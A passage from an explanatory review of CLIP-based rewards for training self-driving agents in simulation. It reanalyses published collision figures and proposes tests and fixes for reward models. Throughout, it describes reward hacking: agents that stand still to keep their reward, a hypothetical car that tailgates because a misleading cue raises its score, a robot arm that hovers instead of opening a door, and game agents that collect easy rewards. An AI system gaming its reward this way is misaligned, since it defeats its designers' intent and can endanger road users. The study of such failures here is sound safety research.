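| | ChatScene-PPO | VLM-RL | DriveVLM-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes with a vehicle collision | 0.813 ± 0.100 | 0.170 ± 0.056 | 0.230 ± 0.053 |
| Collisions with vulnerable road users, whole of training | 556.0 ± 11.1 | 607.7 ± 34.5 | 476.3 ± 175.5 |
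| Share of last 100 episodes with such a collision | 0.327 ± 0.093 | 0.337 ± 0.047 | 0.273 ± 0.032 |
| Average speed (km/h) | 15.47 ± 0.07 | 24.16 ± 0.65 | 22.89 ± 1.69 |
| Distance per episode (m) | 1,390 ± 429 | 1,024 ± 218 | 865 ± 162 |

VLM-RL had the lowest rate of vehicle collisions but the most collisions with vulnerable road users. Huang and colleagues conclude that a goal worded around car accidents doesn't extend to other road users, and that DriveVLM-RL protects them best.

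The spreads make this ranking much less certain. With three runs per system, a difference must be about four times its standard error to pass the usual 5 per cent test. VLM-RL and DriveVLM-RL differ by 131 collisions, only 1.3 times the standard error, and VLM-RL and ChatScene-PPO differ by 52, about 2.5 times. DriveVLM-RL's results also varied so much that at least one of its runs must have had about 578 collisions or more, which is more than any ChatScene-PPO run can have had.

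The collision figures also depend on how far each system drove. If all three systems trained for the same number of steps at roughly the speeds in the table, VLM-RL drove about 56 per cent further than ChatScene-PPO and would have had about 30 per cent *fewer* collisions with vulnerable road users per kilometre. In the last 100 episodes, the share with such a collision was 19 per cent lower for DriveVLM-RL than for VLM-RL, but DriveVLM-RL's episodes were also 16 per cent shorter, so it had less opportunity to hit anyone.

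Another difficulty for the claim about wording is that an agent loses its later rewards when a crash ends the episode, as in LORD. If it earns 0.7 per step and γ is 0.99, those rewards are worth up to 0.7 / (1 − 0.99) = 70 points. All three systems had this incentive to avoid vehicles but not pedestrians. VLM-RL could therefore have learned to avoid vehicles but not pedestrians even if its sentences had covered both equally well. The incentive isn't enough by itself, since ChatScene-PPO hit a vehicle in 81 per cent of episodes. But ChatScene-PPO uses a different learning algorithm from the other two, so its result doesn't show how much of VLM-RL's success with vehicles came from CLIP.

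Pedestrians may also have been too small for CLIP to detect. If a bird's-eye view 224 pixels wide covered 60 metres, a person half a metre wide would be about 2 pixels wide, while a car would measure about 7 by 17 pixels. Rewording the goal wouldn't help much in that case. Some collisions may have had little to do with the reward, because the simulated motorcycles followed closely and often cut in. Braking for a hazard could have caused a motorcycle to hit the car from behind.

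The comparison with DriveVLM-RL can't separate these explanations. That system adds descriptions of pedestrians and cyclists, but it also adds a front camera, an object detector and several frames of context, and it uses a different score range. Any of these changes could have reduced the collisions, if the reduction is real.

Huang and colleagues then tested the trained policies on ten routes. The success rates were 0.47 for ChatScene-PPO, 0.40 for VLM-RL and 0.50 for DriveVLM-RL, or about 14, 12 and 15 successes in 30 drives. DriveVLM-RL's average collision speed was 0.69 km/h, compared with 3.91 for ChatScene-PPO and 4.59 for VLM-RL, though VLM-RL's figure had a standard deviation of 4.09. These results fit the researchers' view that DriveVLM-RL brakes before impact, but they don't separate collisions with vehicles from collisions with vulnerable road users.

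According to the paper's abstract, DriveVLM-RL "maintains low collision rates through semantic risk reasoning alone" in this experiment. This claim is too strong, because more than a quarter of its last 100 training episodes still included a collision with a vulnerable road user, and vehicle collisions ended the episode. The explanation about wording is still plausible. A direct test would be to add a sentence such as "a car has hit a pedestrian" to VLM-RL, leave everything else unchanged, and count collisions per kilometre over more than three runs.

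## How training turns a wrong score into wrong driving

A test on a fixed set of pictures shows how often CLIP's score is wrong for those pictures. During training, however, the agent's driving determines which pictures CLIP scores. If CLIP scores an unsafe situation too highly, training reinforces the actions that led to it. The car then gets into that situation more often, so an error that was rare at first can become common.

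### Why training finds the errors

Even errors that average out to zero can mislead the agent. Suppose there are 100 equally safe situations, and CLIP's score for each has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.005. If the agent ended up in one at random, the expected error would be zero. If it seeks out the one with the highest score, the expected error is about 0.0125, because that situation has the highest error. With 1,000 situations to choose from, the expected error rises to about 0.016, even though CLIP is just as accurate. VLM-RL's band of scores is 0.03 wide, so these errors correspond to about 42 and 54 per cent of the maximum speed.

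Actual driving gives the agent less choice than this. VLM-RL assigns the car a route and ends the episode if the car collides, strays more than 3 metres from the centre line, or stays below 1 km/h for more than 90 seconds. These rules keep the car away from many places where the score might be wrong, such as a pavement or a field, but the car can still choose its speed, its position in the lane and its distance from other vehicles.

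Training also changes the pictures CLIP has to score. At first the car steers almost at random, and later it repeats whatever has earned reward. A score that worked well on recordings of ordinary driving may be wrong for a car half a metre behind a van, because ordinary drivers rarely get that close. CLIP's weights stay fixed, so it can't learn from the new pictures.

When the score for a situation is too low, by contrast, the agent tends to avoid that situation, so the error comes up less often as training goes on. This does little harm if the agent can reach its destination another way. But if CLIP scored every junction as if it were a collision, the agent might never learn to cross one.

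### Cues the agent can change and cues it can't

The agent can exploit a spurious cue only if its actions affect how often the cue appears. It can change its lane position, its following distance and, to some extent, what else is in view, but not the weather, the time of day or the style of the buildings.

A policy can learn to exploit a visual cue that is absent from its own input. In VLM-RL, the policy receives a coloured bird's-eye view, while CLIP probably scores a camera picture. Suppose the reward were simply the CLIP score, CLIP gave higher scores to pictures with more open sky, and driving near the left edge of the lane brought more sky into the picture. Steering left would then earn more reward on average, so training would reinforce it, even though the bird's-eye view doesn't show the sky.

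A cue the agent can't control, such as darkness, matters little under LORD if it shifts every score equally, but in VLM-RL it changes the target speed. In the earlier street example, the target was 20 km/h by day and 15 km/h at night, with a maximum of 30 km/h. The bird's-eye view looks the same day and night, so the policy has to pick one speed for both. If half of the training is at night, any speed from 15 to 20 km/h earns the same average speed reward, about 0.92. If most is by day, 20 km/h earns the most. The policy may therefore learn a speed that is wrong for one of the conditions, and the unpredictable changes in reward add noise to its training.

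The agent can only partly control some cues. It can't remove a parked ambulance, but it can control how long it stays nearby. If the reward were just the image's similarity to "the road is clear", the agent could raise its total reward by hurrying past the ambulance and lingering on an empty stretch of road.

### When a misleading cue outweighs a safe gap

An invented example on VLM-RL's scale shows when a cue becomes dangerous. Suppose a street scene has a base score of −0.020. A safe gap to the vehicle ahead rightly adds 0.010, and having few vehicles in view adds 0.015. The car is following a van in traffic. If the car moves closer, the van will hide most of the vehicles further ahead, but the gap will no longer be safe.

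| Situation | Raw score | Target speed, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Safe gap, many vehicles in view | −0.010 | 67% |
| Unsafe gap, few vehicles in view | −0.005 | 83% |
| Unsafe gap, many vehicles in view | −0.020 | 33% |
| Safe gap, few vehicles in view | +0.005, cut to 0 | 100% |

A safe gap on a quiet road scores highest, but the car can't get that score while it is behind the van. Its only options are the situations in the first two rows, and the unsafe gap scores higher. If the reward were the raw score, the agent would learn to tailgate.

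Tailgating scores higher because the misleading cue adds more than the safe gap does. If having few vehicles in view added only 0.008, tailgating would score −0.012, below the −0.010 for the safe gap, and an agent that maximised the score would keep its distance. CLIP would still be responding to the misleading cue, but in this situation the error wouldn't change the agent's choice.

VLM-RL's formula makes the incentive less direct because it rewards the agent for driving at the target speed, not for a high score. With a maximum of 30 km/h, the target is 20 km/h with the safe gap and 25 km/h when tailgating, and a car that drives at the target earns the full speed reward of 1 in either case. But if the van is travelling at 25 km/h, a car matching its speed earns only 0.83 at a safe distance and 1 right behind it. The agent could also earn 1 by slowing to 20 km/h and letting the van pull away,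 so it can get the full reward without tailgating.

The formula can still reward dangerous driving once the car is too close. If the vehicles ahead were visible, the target would be 10 km/h, and the car would get the most reward by dropping back. With them hidden, the target rises to 25 km/h, so the car gets the most reward by keeping up its speed at an unsafe distance. An error of only 0.008 from the cue would have a similar effect, raising the target from 10 to 18 km/h.

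### Cars that learned to stand still

The most obvious failure in the published CARLA experiments is a car that hardly moves. In VLM-RL, Huang and colleagues trained LORD and three other earlier reward designs that rely on CLIP alone:

- VLM-SR gives a reward only when the similarity to a goal sentence, after normalisation, passes a threshold.
- RoboCLIP originally compared a whole video with a task description. Huang and colleagues adapted it to score each frame.
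- VLM-RM is the method that Rocamonde and colleagues used for the humanoid, here with sentences such as "a car" as the baseline and "a car is driving safely" as the goal.

They also trained LORD-Speed, which adds a speed reward to LORD, and TIRL, the hand-written reward that only penalises collisions. The results are averages over three training runs. The training figures come from the end of each run, while the tests used the best saved version of the policy.

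| Reward | Speed in training (km/h) | Share of training episodes with a collision | Speed in tests (km/h) | Success rate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-SR | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0% |
| RoboCLIP | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0% |
| VLM-RM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0% |
| LORD | 0.08 | 0.095 | 0.17 | 0% |
| LORD-Speed | 18.1 | 0.92 | 18.9 | 67% |
| TIRL (no CLIP) | 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.37 | 0% |
| VLM-RL | 17.4 | 0.68 | 19.3 | 93% |

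The cars in the CLIP-only designs barely moved, so their low collision rates don't show that they drove safely. LORD-Speed's collision rate was 0.92, but VLM-RL also had a collision in 68 per cent of its training episodes, which could be up to 3 kilometres long. Per kilometre, LORD-Speed had 5.4 collisions and VLM-RL had 2.5.

For DriveVLM-RL, Huang and colleagues retrained the same four CLIP-only designs in traffic that also included pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. In tests, the cars again averaged 0.06 to 0.36 km/h and completed no routes. Training speeds were much higher than before: 1.49 km/h for VLM-SR, 11.05 for RoboCLIP, 10.86 for VLM-RM and 15.77 for LORD.

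LORD's reported training speed of 15.77 km/h is hard to reconcile with its other results. Huang and colleagues say LORD's agent avoided collisions by suppressing movement, and it covered only 111 metres per episode. The collision figures also suggest that it was slow. Dividing collisions per time step by collisions per metre gives a rough distance per step of about 0.007 metres for LORD and 0.27 metres for VLM-RL. LORD's speed would then be about a fortieth of VLM-RL's, or roughly half a kilometre per hour. This is only a rough check because LORD's results varied greatly between runs, but the reported speed is weak evidence that its agent learned to drive.

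LORD's failure in the tests is unlikely to be mainly due to overfitting, in which a policy learns habits that work only in its training environment. Huang and colleagues give that explanation, but in the earlier experiment LORD's car stood still during training too.

### Why the cars stood still

A spurious cue could make a car stand still if, for example, the view from its starting position scored higher than the views along the route. But TIRL's car also stood still, even though TIRL's reward doesn't use pictures. Huang and colleagues call this a local optimum, meaning a policy that small changes can't improve, but no policy could do better under TIRL's reward. The highest possible total is 0, and a parked car gets it as long as nobody hits it.

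The CLIP-only rewards also give the car no direct incentive to make progress. A single picture can't show whether a car is moving, so a parked car may match "a car is driving safely" as well as a moving one. Under LORD, a nearly constant positive reward can even make driving a bad choice. Suppose the reward is 0.8 per step, γ is 0.99, and driving carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a crash at each step, while standing still carries none. The expected total is 80 points for standing still and about 73 for driving. Driving would break even only if the views along the road raised the reward by about 0.08 per step, to 0.88, but in the earlier illustration of LORD, the picture changed the reward by only 0.05.

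The rule that ends an episode when the car stands still for more than 90 seconds may not help much. If the simulator ran at ten steps per second, the episode would end after about 900 steps of standing still, and discounting would reduce a reward that far ahead to about a ten-thousandth of its original value.

Two comparisons support this explanation. Adding a speed reward was enough to get LORD's car moving. The version of VLM-RL with only the collision sentence, which describes much the same danger as LORD's sentence, averaged 19.2 km/h in tests. That version turned the score into a target speed and included the other parts of VLM-RL's reward, so using only a negative sentence doesn't by itself make a car stand still.

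However, a car can learn to barely move even when its reward includes an incentive to make progress. ASAP-RL, a hand-written reward, rewards forward progress, overtaking and reaching the destination, yet its car averaged only 1.25 km/h in tests. VLM-RL's car averaged about 2 km/h when Huang and colleagues replaced its CLIP model with the next smaller one, ViT-H-14, apparently leaving the rest of the design unchanged.

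One possible reason is that the score range no longer fit the model's scores. If ViT-H-14 gives most scenes a raw score near or below −0.03, the target speed is close to zero and the car gets the most reward by driving very slowly. Results for the smallest model, ViT-B-32, are consistent with this. In a recording of a side collision, its score stayed around −0.02, which corresponds to a third of the maximum speed. The car trained with it drove much more slowly than the one trained with the largest model. Huang and colleagues report only one score range and don't say whether they adjusted it for each model.

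An uninformative score may also have contributed to the four CLIP-only failures. ViT-B-32's score hardly changed during the collision, and a car can't learn much about driving from a reward that barely responds to a crash. The largest model's score did respond, but the VLM-RL paper doesn't specify which CLIP model the four designs used. LORD-Speed's many collisions suggest that its CLIP term had too little influence to restrain the car, which could be because the score was uninformative or because the speed reward had too much weight.

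For the DriveVLM-RL paper, Huang and colleagues trained a version that used the combined CLIP score directly as its reward, without the speed, lane and heading factors or the collision penalty. In tests, this version averaged 14.02 km/h, almost the same as the full system's 14.54, and reached its destination 40 per cent of the time. They describe the result as "defensive stagnation" and say that such an agent can maximise its reward by staying nearly stationary, which doesn't match the speed they measured. This was a single training run, but it shows that a car can learn to move without an explicit reward for progress.

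A missing incentive to make progress is still the best-supported explanation for the four CLIP-only failures. There is no direct evidence that a spurious cue caused them. To test for one, researchers would have to find a feature that raised the score of the stationary car's view, remove it and see whether the car moved after retraining.

### Falsely high rewards outside driving

A robot experiment shows more clearly how an agent can follow a wrong score. In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm using CLIP-style similarity between the current picture and a written task. To open a door, the arm should grip the handle and pull. Instead, it moved to where the gripper would be after the door had opened, without touching the handle. It got stuck there and never opened the door during training. In a similar window task, the arm moved close to the window but again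 didn't touch the handle.

The gripper's position is an obvious candidate for the cue. A picture of an opened door would show the gripper in that place, and moving there is much easier than opening the door. Fu and colleagues attribute the inaccurate reward to differences between CLIP's training data and the robot's surroundings. They didn't change the gripper's position while keeping the rest of the picture the same, so the experiment doesn't prove that the position raised the score.

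In a recording of an expert policy pressing a button, the similarity score captured some aspects of the task but didn't rise steadily as the robot got closer to finishing. The same difficulty made the plain version of MountainCar fail.

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied whether rewards that are too high do more harm than rewards that are too low. They trained agents in Crafter (a game that resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft), the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and a grid-world navigation task. The agents received a reward for reaching a final goal, plus extra rewards from CLIP or a related video model for following written instructions along the way. Although the researchers had fine-tuned these models on recordings of expert play, the agents often did worse than agents whose only extra reward was for exploring unfamiliar situations.

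To find out why, Huang, Liu and colleagues altered matching pairs of recordings and instructions so that they no longer matched. They played recordings backwards, negated instructions, swapped the order of two tasks or cut one task out. The models often still gave the altered pairs high scores. For example, a model might reward an agent for just picking up a tool when the instruction was to pick it up and then repair a machine. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents learned to collect reward through easy actions, such as moving in a certain direction, instead of the harder and more precisely timed ones that the game required.

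The researchers also simulated reward models with only one kind of error. Performance fell more when the model rewarded failed attempts than when it withheld reward from successful ones. They explain this theoretically by treating the extra reward as an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal. If the goal is worth 1 point and is T steps away, its discounted value is γᵀ. With γ = 0.99, a goal 40 steps away is worth about 0.67. If a false reward makes the goal seem only 10 steps away, the estimate rises to about 0.90, so the agent overvalues its current situation.

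They prove that such overestimates can raise an upper limit on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one, while underestimates leave that limit unchanged. The simulated errors are more direct evidence, because a higher limit doesn't mean the policy must perform worse.

The finding may not fully apply to driving rewards. In the games, an agent that misses an extra reward can still learn from the final goal or from other instructions. In VLM-RL, a score that is too low rewards the car for slowing down or stopping, which may be why the car crawled with ViT-H-14. Falsely high scores are probably worse for safety because they can reward speed near a hazard, but falsely low ones can prevent a car from learning to drive.

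### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

*Reward hacking* means that an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want, because the reward overvalues bad behaviour. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is correct, but the policy learns a different goal that produces the same behaviour during training. One way to tell them apart is to calculate the reward for the bad behaviour. In CoinRun, the agent that ran past the moved coin missed its reward, so this was goal misgeneralisation. If a tailgating car earned more than a careful one, that would be reward hacking.

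The Montezuma agents fit the definition of reward hacking, and Huang, Liu and colleagues describe them that way. The robot arm at the unopened door probably fits too, because it learned to stay in a position where the inaccurate score was high. TIRL's parked car is the clearest case in driving, because it earns the highest possible reward without moving. This happens because the designers left progress out of the reward formula, not because CLIP made an error.

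The stationary CLIP-trained cars probably belong in the same category if standing still earned them as much reward as driving would have. Huang and colleagues didn't publish that comparison, so it's also possible that training failed to find a policy with a higher reward, which would be neither reward hacking nor goal misgeneralisation. LORD-Speed may have been hacking its reward if it gained more from the extra reward for speed than it lost through collisions, but they didn't report those totals either.

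None of these driving results is a clear case of goal misgeneralisation. To show one, researchers would need a car that drives well in its training town and badly elsewhere, and evidence that the reward still ranks good driving above bad there. A lower success rate in a new town isn't enough, because the car may still have the right goal but lack the skill to handle the new roads. If the policy learned a bad habit from a wrong score in the training town, that habit results from reward hacking, even if it causes a crash only somewhere else.

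DriveVLM-RL (Huang et al.) says that multiplying the reward terms instead of adding them helps prevent reward hacking. But multiplication doesn't correct a wrong CLIP score. In the van example, the tailgating car could stay perfectly centred in its lane and earn the full reward.

The tailgating car is a plausible prediction, but there is no direct evidence for it yet. VLM-RL and DriveVLM-RL didn't test whether an agent exploits an identified visual cue in CLIP's score, and the LORD and CLIP-RLDrive experiments described earlier don't show this either. Lindner and colleagues saw what looked like exploitation of smaller CLIP models, but in a simulated humanoid. A convincing driving experiment would first show that a cue raises the score without making the scene safer. It would then show that a car trained with CLIP produces that cue more often than one trained without it, and that this behavior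 disappears after retraining with the cue's effect on the score removed.

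## How to test the reward model itself

Researchers can test a reward model without training a policy, by applying it to recorded scenes that people have already compared for safety.

### Ranking pairs of scenes

Each pair contains a safer scene and a more dangerous one, such as the same street with a pedestrian on the pavement and then in the lane. The reward model scores both:

accuracy = number of pairs with r(safer) > r(more dangerous) / number of pairs

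A tie counts as an error, since equal rewards give the agent no reason to prefer the safer scene. *DriveJudge* (2026) uses a similar formula to test measures of driving quality on 862 pairs of possible paths for a car. GPT-4 chose the better path in each pair, and people checked its choices. The researchers dropped the pairs without a clear winner, which makes the labels more reliable but the test easier.

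Both scenes in a pair should come from the same setting, and the test should count correct rankings separately for each kind of shift (night, rain, a new town, a higher camera). In the earlier invented example with wide and narrow gaps, CLIP ranked the pair correctly by day and wrongly at night. A combined accuracy of 50 per cent would not show that the error occurred at night.

VLM-RL's formula turns the score into a target speed, so the test needs pairs with the same scene and different speeds as well as pictures to rank. With a pedestrian in the lane and a maximum speed of 30 km/h, a car at 5 km/h earns a higher speed reward than one at 20 km/h only if the target is below 12.5 km/h, which requires a raw score below −0.0175. A score of −0.012 might be lower than the score for the clear street, and so pass the picture test, but it would still favour the faster car.

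Researchers can also compare whole drives, as Knox and colleagues did with the crash and the parked car. They also suggest a check for bad behaviour observed in a recorded drive, in which researchers change the drive as little as possible to remove the behaviour, then compare the total rewards of the two versions. If the version with the bad behaviour earns more, the reward probably has a loophole.

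### Changing the cue and the danger separately

A correct ranking doesn't show whether the reward model responded to the danger or to a cue that appeared with it. Researchers can separate the two by varying each independently in the same scene. In this invented example, which uses raw scores, the suspected cue is the flashing lights of a parked police car, and the danger is a pedestrian in the lane.

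| | Lights off | Lights on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on the pavement | −0.008 | −0.016 |
| Pedestrian in the lane | −0.014 | −0.022 |

The score correctly falls by 0.006 when the pedestrian steps into the lane and the lights stay the same. It falls by 0.008 when the lights come on and the pedestrian stays put, although the danger is the same. Because the lights have the larger effect, the safe street with flashing lights scores lower (−0.016) than the dangerous street without them (−0.014). This reward would pass a test that changed only the pedestrian.

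Such edits are easy to make in a simulator. For real camera images, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes small edits that insert a hazard into a recorded driving scene. The paper uses them to test whether driving models react sensibly, but the same edited images could test a reward model. Researchers would also need to insert a harmless object in the same way, because traces of the editing alone might change the score.

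Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used hand-made inputs of this kind on a simple grid game. The agent earned 1 point for reaching and covering a goal block, and a network learned to predict this reward from expert play. When they removed the block, the network still predicted a reward close to 1. It had learned to predict the reward whenever no block was visible, which in normal play happened only when the agent was covering it.

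They then added a second goal block, so that one always remained visible. The network's rewards were now badly wrong, but a policy trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Reaching a block still earned slightly more than not reaching one. A cue-swapping test can therefore show that a reward depends on a cue, but not how much that dependence will harm training.

### How a pooled figure hides a failure

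Suppose a reward model ranks 95 per cent of pairs correctly when the cue and safety agree, but only 40 per cent when they conflict. In a test set of 2,000 pairs, they agree in 1,900 and conflict in 100:

| | Pairs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue and safety agree | 1,900 | 1,805 | 95% |
| Cue and safety conflict | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All pairs | 2,000 | 1,845 | 92% |

The model does worse than chance on the conflicting pairs, despite its pooled accuracy of 92 per cent. Another model with 80 per cent accuracy on the conflicting pairs and 93 per cent on the rest would have the same pooled accuracy and be much safer to train on. This difference matters because an agent that follows the cue will produce more of the conflicting scenes. If conflicting pairs made up half of the total, the first model's accuracy would fall to 67.5 per cent.

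The test also needs enough conflicting pairs to estimate accuracy on them reliably. A random sample of 200 pairs would contain about ten, and 4 correct out of 10 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. It's better to construct a few hundred conflicting pairs.

Data from *DriveCritic* (2025), the source of DriveJudge's pairs, show a similar imbalance. The human driver's path was preferred in 608 of the 663 pairs that traded lane keeping against progress, and in 304 of the 503 that differed only in progress. An evaluator that always chose the human path would score 78 per cent overall without judging the traffic, and only its 60 per cent score on the progress-only pairs would hint at a problem.

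### Swapping the sentence

A paired test can also keep the scene fixed and change the words. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this with driving policies that take spoken-style instructions. It runs the simulator twice from the same situation with conflicting instructions, such as turning left and going straight, both of which are possible and safe. A policy that always turns left succeeds on half of the individual instructions but on none of the pairs.

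The main CARLA tests used 64 pairs of opposite instructions, in three wordings each. Of the successful drives, 93.2 per cent had no matching success under the opposite instruction. One system, LMDrive, completed 12 per cent of the individual instructions but never both in a pair. These tests evaluated driving policies, so the results are not evidence about any reward model.

This design would be easy to apply to reward models. A test could score recordings of a left turn and of a car going straight against both instructions. The left turn should score higher than the other recording under "turn left" and lower under "go straight", and the pair counts as correct only if both rankings are right. A reward model that prefers the same recording whatever the instruction would get half of the rankings right but none of the pairs. For VLM-RL, the test could use its clear-road and collision sentences,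 with pictures of each situation.

Another test is to reword the task without changing its meaning and check whether the score changes. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) scored 2,390 recordings of real robots against 21,673 rewordings of their tasks, and counted how often the same recording received both a failing score (1 or 2 out of 5) and a passing one (4 or 5). With GPT-5.1, this happened for 15 per cent of recordings when only individual words changed, and for 30 per cent when the rewording switched between describing an action and describing its result. For a smaller model trained specifically to score robots, the figures were 3 and 9 per cent.

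A stable score can still be wrong. When Jeung and colleagues changed only individual words, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave contradictory results on 5 per cent of recordings and Gemini 3 Flash on 27 per cent, but Gemini's scores were closer to the human ones on average. These models generate text, so the rates don't carry over to CLIP similarity scores. The same test can still be used on CLIP, by rewording a prompt such as "the road is clear" and checking whether the score changes.

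### Score ranges and simulator measurements

The next check for VLM-RL is to compare the raw scores in each new setting with the band from −0.03 to 0. For example, a safe street might score −0.005 and a hazard −0.022 in the training town, which gives target speeds of 25 and 8 km/h. If every score in a new town is 0.02 higher, the ranking stays correct, but the targets become 30 and 28 km/h. Plotting the scores separately for safe and dangerous scenes would reveal this shift. The plot could still miss a reversed ranking among similar scenes, because the overall spread of scores might look normal.

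A simulator also records exact quantities, such as the gap to the next car or the time left before a collision, and researchers can calculate how well the reward correlates with them. This test covers far more scenes than hand-labelled pairs do. But a high correlation may come mostly from easy contrasts, such as empty roads against crashes, while the agent learns from small differences between successive frames.

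### Tests of driving rewards so far

Çakar, Hamdan and colleagues come closest to such a test in *RELACS*. They built a CARLA dataset in which the car sometimes drives like an expert and sometimes deliberately deviates, such as by turning the wrong way or failing to brake. They trained a reward model on short video segments to predict rule violations, distance covered and the value of the current situation.

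On held-out simulator drives, RELACS's scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the true ones, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Two rewards based on how well a video model predicts the footage reached only 0.08 and 0.11. RELACS was least accurate on the worst drives, and it scored them too high, which is the more dangerous error. Drives with true scores between 0 and 0.2 received 0.37 on average.

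Çakar and colleagues also scored real driving videos from YouTube. Expert driving averaged 0.92, near-crashes 0.82 and crashes 0.54, with a rank correlation of 0.66. This is encouraging evidence that a reward learned in simulation can rank real driving. But crash videos may also differ from expert ones in their cameras, roads or weather, and the published results don't separately report pairs of videos where these cues conflict with safety. On another dataset, the model gave real images an average value of 0.79 and rendered ones 0.61. The driving in the two groups wasn't matched, so it's unclear how much of that gap comes from the rendering.

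*DriveReward* presents a reward model that writes out its assessment, and a benchmark of 5,000 randomly chosen samples from NAVSIM, a collection of real driving data. The paper reports results separately for collisions, staying on the road, following the route, obeying traffic rules and progress, which avoids some of the pooling problem. On collisions, general models with 2 to 8 billion parameters were right 30 to 64 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the specialised model.

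Its 98 per cent score on traffic rules is harder to interpret because another vision-language model produced those labels, so a mistake both models make would count as a correct answer. The specialised model also trained on NAVSIM data, so the benchmark doesn't test it in a new setting. Neither benchmark includes results for a CLIP similarity reward like those in LORD or VLM-RL.

### Distances between reward functions

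Two rewards can give different numbers and still train the same policy. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step doesn't either, where γ is the discount factor, Φ is any bounded function of the situation, and s and s′ are the situations before and after the step. Over an endless drive, these additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting point.

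Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed the EPIC distance to ignore such differences. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here a is the action, the capital letters stand for randomly drawn situations and actions, and E is the average over them. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), as in the kneeling experiment, but ρ is now the correlation between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of steps. If both rewards depend only on the situation reached, standardising only subtracts a constant from each, so Rocamonde and colleagues could use the plain correlation.

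EPIC can miss problems in driving rewards because it ignores constant shifts. On VLM-RL's raw scores, it would miss the problem in the new town, where every score rose by 0.02, so the comparison should use the final reward. EPIC can also miss an incentive to crash when crashes end the drive. LORD's reward of 1 − sim and a reward of −sim differ only by a constant, so their EPIC distance is zero if the test data contain only ongoing driving. But with −sim the agent loses points at every step and could gain by crashing early. Including the ended drive as a situation with zero reward would expose the difference.

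Researchers also need a trustworthy reward to compare the model's against, but the hand-written rewards that Knox and colleagues examined often gave a higher score to crashing than to staying parked.

### Situations missing from the test set

Training can lead the agent to high-scoring situations that a fixed test set doesn't contain. Gleave and colleagues showed how badly this can go wrong, using a reward they called Mirage. In a simple maze, Mirage matched the true reward almost everywhere but gave an even higher reward at a rarely visited spot far from the goal. They compared it with a reward learned from correct labels. The last column gives the true return of policies trained on each reward, and values closer to zero are better.

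| Reward | EPIC distance, random movement | EPIC distance, expert movement | EPIC distance, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looked better than the learned reward when tested on random or expert movement alone, but the policy trained with it was much worse. Only the mixture of random and expert movement reached the spot often enough to reveal the error.

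Their mathematical guarantee has the same gap. It limits the return lost by training on the wrong reward to

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ the size of the true reward, and K how many times more often the best policies for the two rewards visit a step than the test data do. If one of those policies reaches a situation that the test data never include, no finite K works and the guarantee no longer applies. Even with full coverage, it's loose. For rewards between 0 and 1 with ‖R‖ close to 1, K = 10 and γ = 0.99, the limit is informative only if D is below about 0.006.

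The most direct way to find the missing situations is to train a new policy in the new setting while keeping the reward unchanged, including its sentences and score range. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues recommend retraining in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) because a reward can look good with the policy that developed alongside it but fail to train a new one. In their experiments with a simulated running robot, training the original policy longer between rounds of feedback improved that policy but worsened new policies trained on the finished reward. They suspect that the reward had been trained on too few examples of mediocre running to guide a new policy. This applies less directly to CLIP, whose weights stay fixed, but engineers could cause a similar problem by adjusting the score range while watching only one policy.

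Retraining is also an imperfect test. If the new policy drives badly, the learning algorithm may be at fault, so researchers need a comparison policy trained in the same town with a reward they trust. Even if the new policy drives well, the reward may still be wrong about situations the policy had no reason to enter. The length of training also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that new policies trained on corrected rewards did nearly as well as possible in three simulated tasks, but in one of them, managing blood glucose, performance got worse with much longer training.

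Retraining also supplies better test data. Researchers can save the frames that earned the new policy its highest rewards, ask people to judge how safe each one is, and add those the reward model misjudged to the paired test. They would need to repeat this after each change to the reward, because the next policy may earn high rewards through different errors.

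## Changes to the reward that may reduce the errors

Researchers have changed CLIP-based rewards in several ways, each of which addresses only some of the errors. Adding a second sentence can cancel the effect of darkness or plain graphics on the score, but it won't help CLIP detect whether a pedestrian is walking. A larger model that processes several frames might detect this, but only if something triggers the check.

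### Baseline projection

Rocamonde and colleagues designed baseline projection, the two-sentence method from their MountainCar experiments, to reduce the influence of features unrelated to the goal.

Think of the baseline sentence and the goal sentence as two points, b and g, with a straight line through them. The picture's vector s lies somewhere off this line. Let t be its position along the line (0 at the baseline, 1 at the goal), d its distance from the line, and L the distance between b and g. By Pythagoras' theorem, the reward formula given earlier then becomes

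R = 1 − ½[(1 − t)²L² + (1 − α)²d²]

The setting α determines how much the distance from the line counts, from fully at 0 to not at all at 1. Because all three vectors have length 1, the position along the line is

t = ½ + (sim(image, goal) − sim(image, baseline)) / L²

With α = 1 and t below 1, the reward therefore ranks pictures by the difference between two similarities, as a reward with contrasting goals does. But its second sentence is neutral instead of describing an accident.

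If darkness lowers the image's similarity to both the goal and the baseline by 0.02, the ordinary score falls by 0.02, but the projected reward falls by only 0.005 at α = 0.5 and doesn't change at α = 1. If darkness lowers the similarity to the goal by 0.02 and to the baseline by 0.01, some of the error remains at every value of α.

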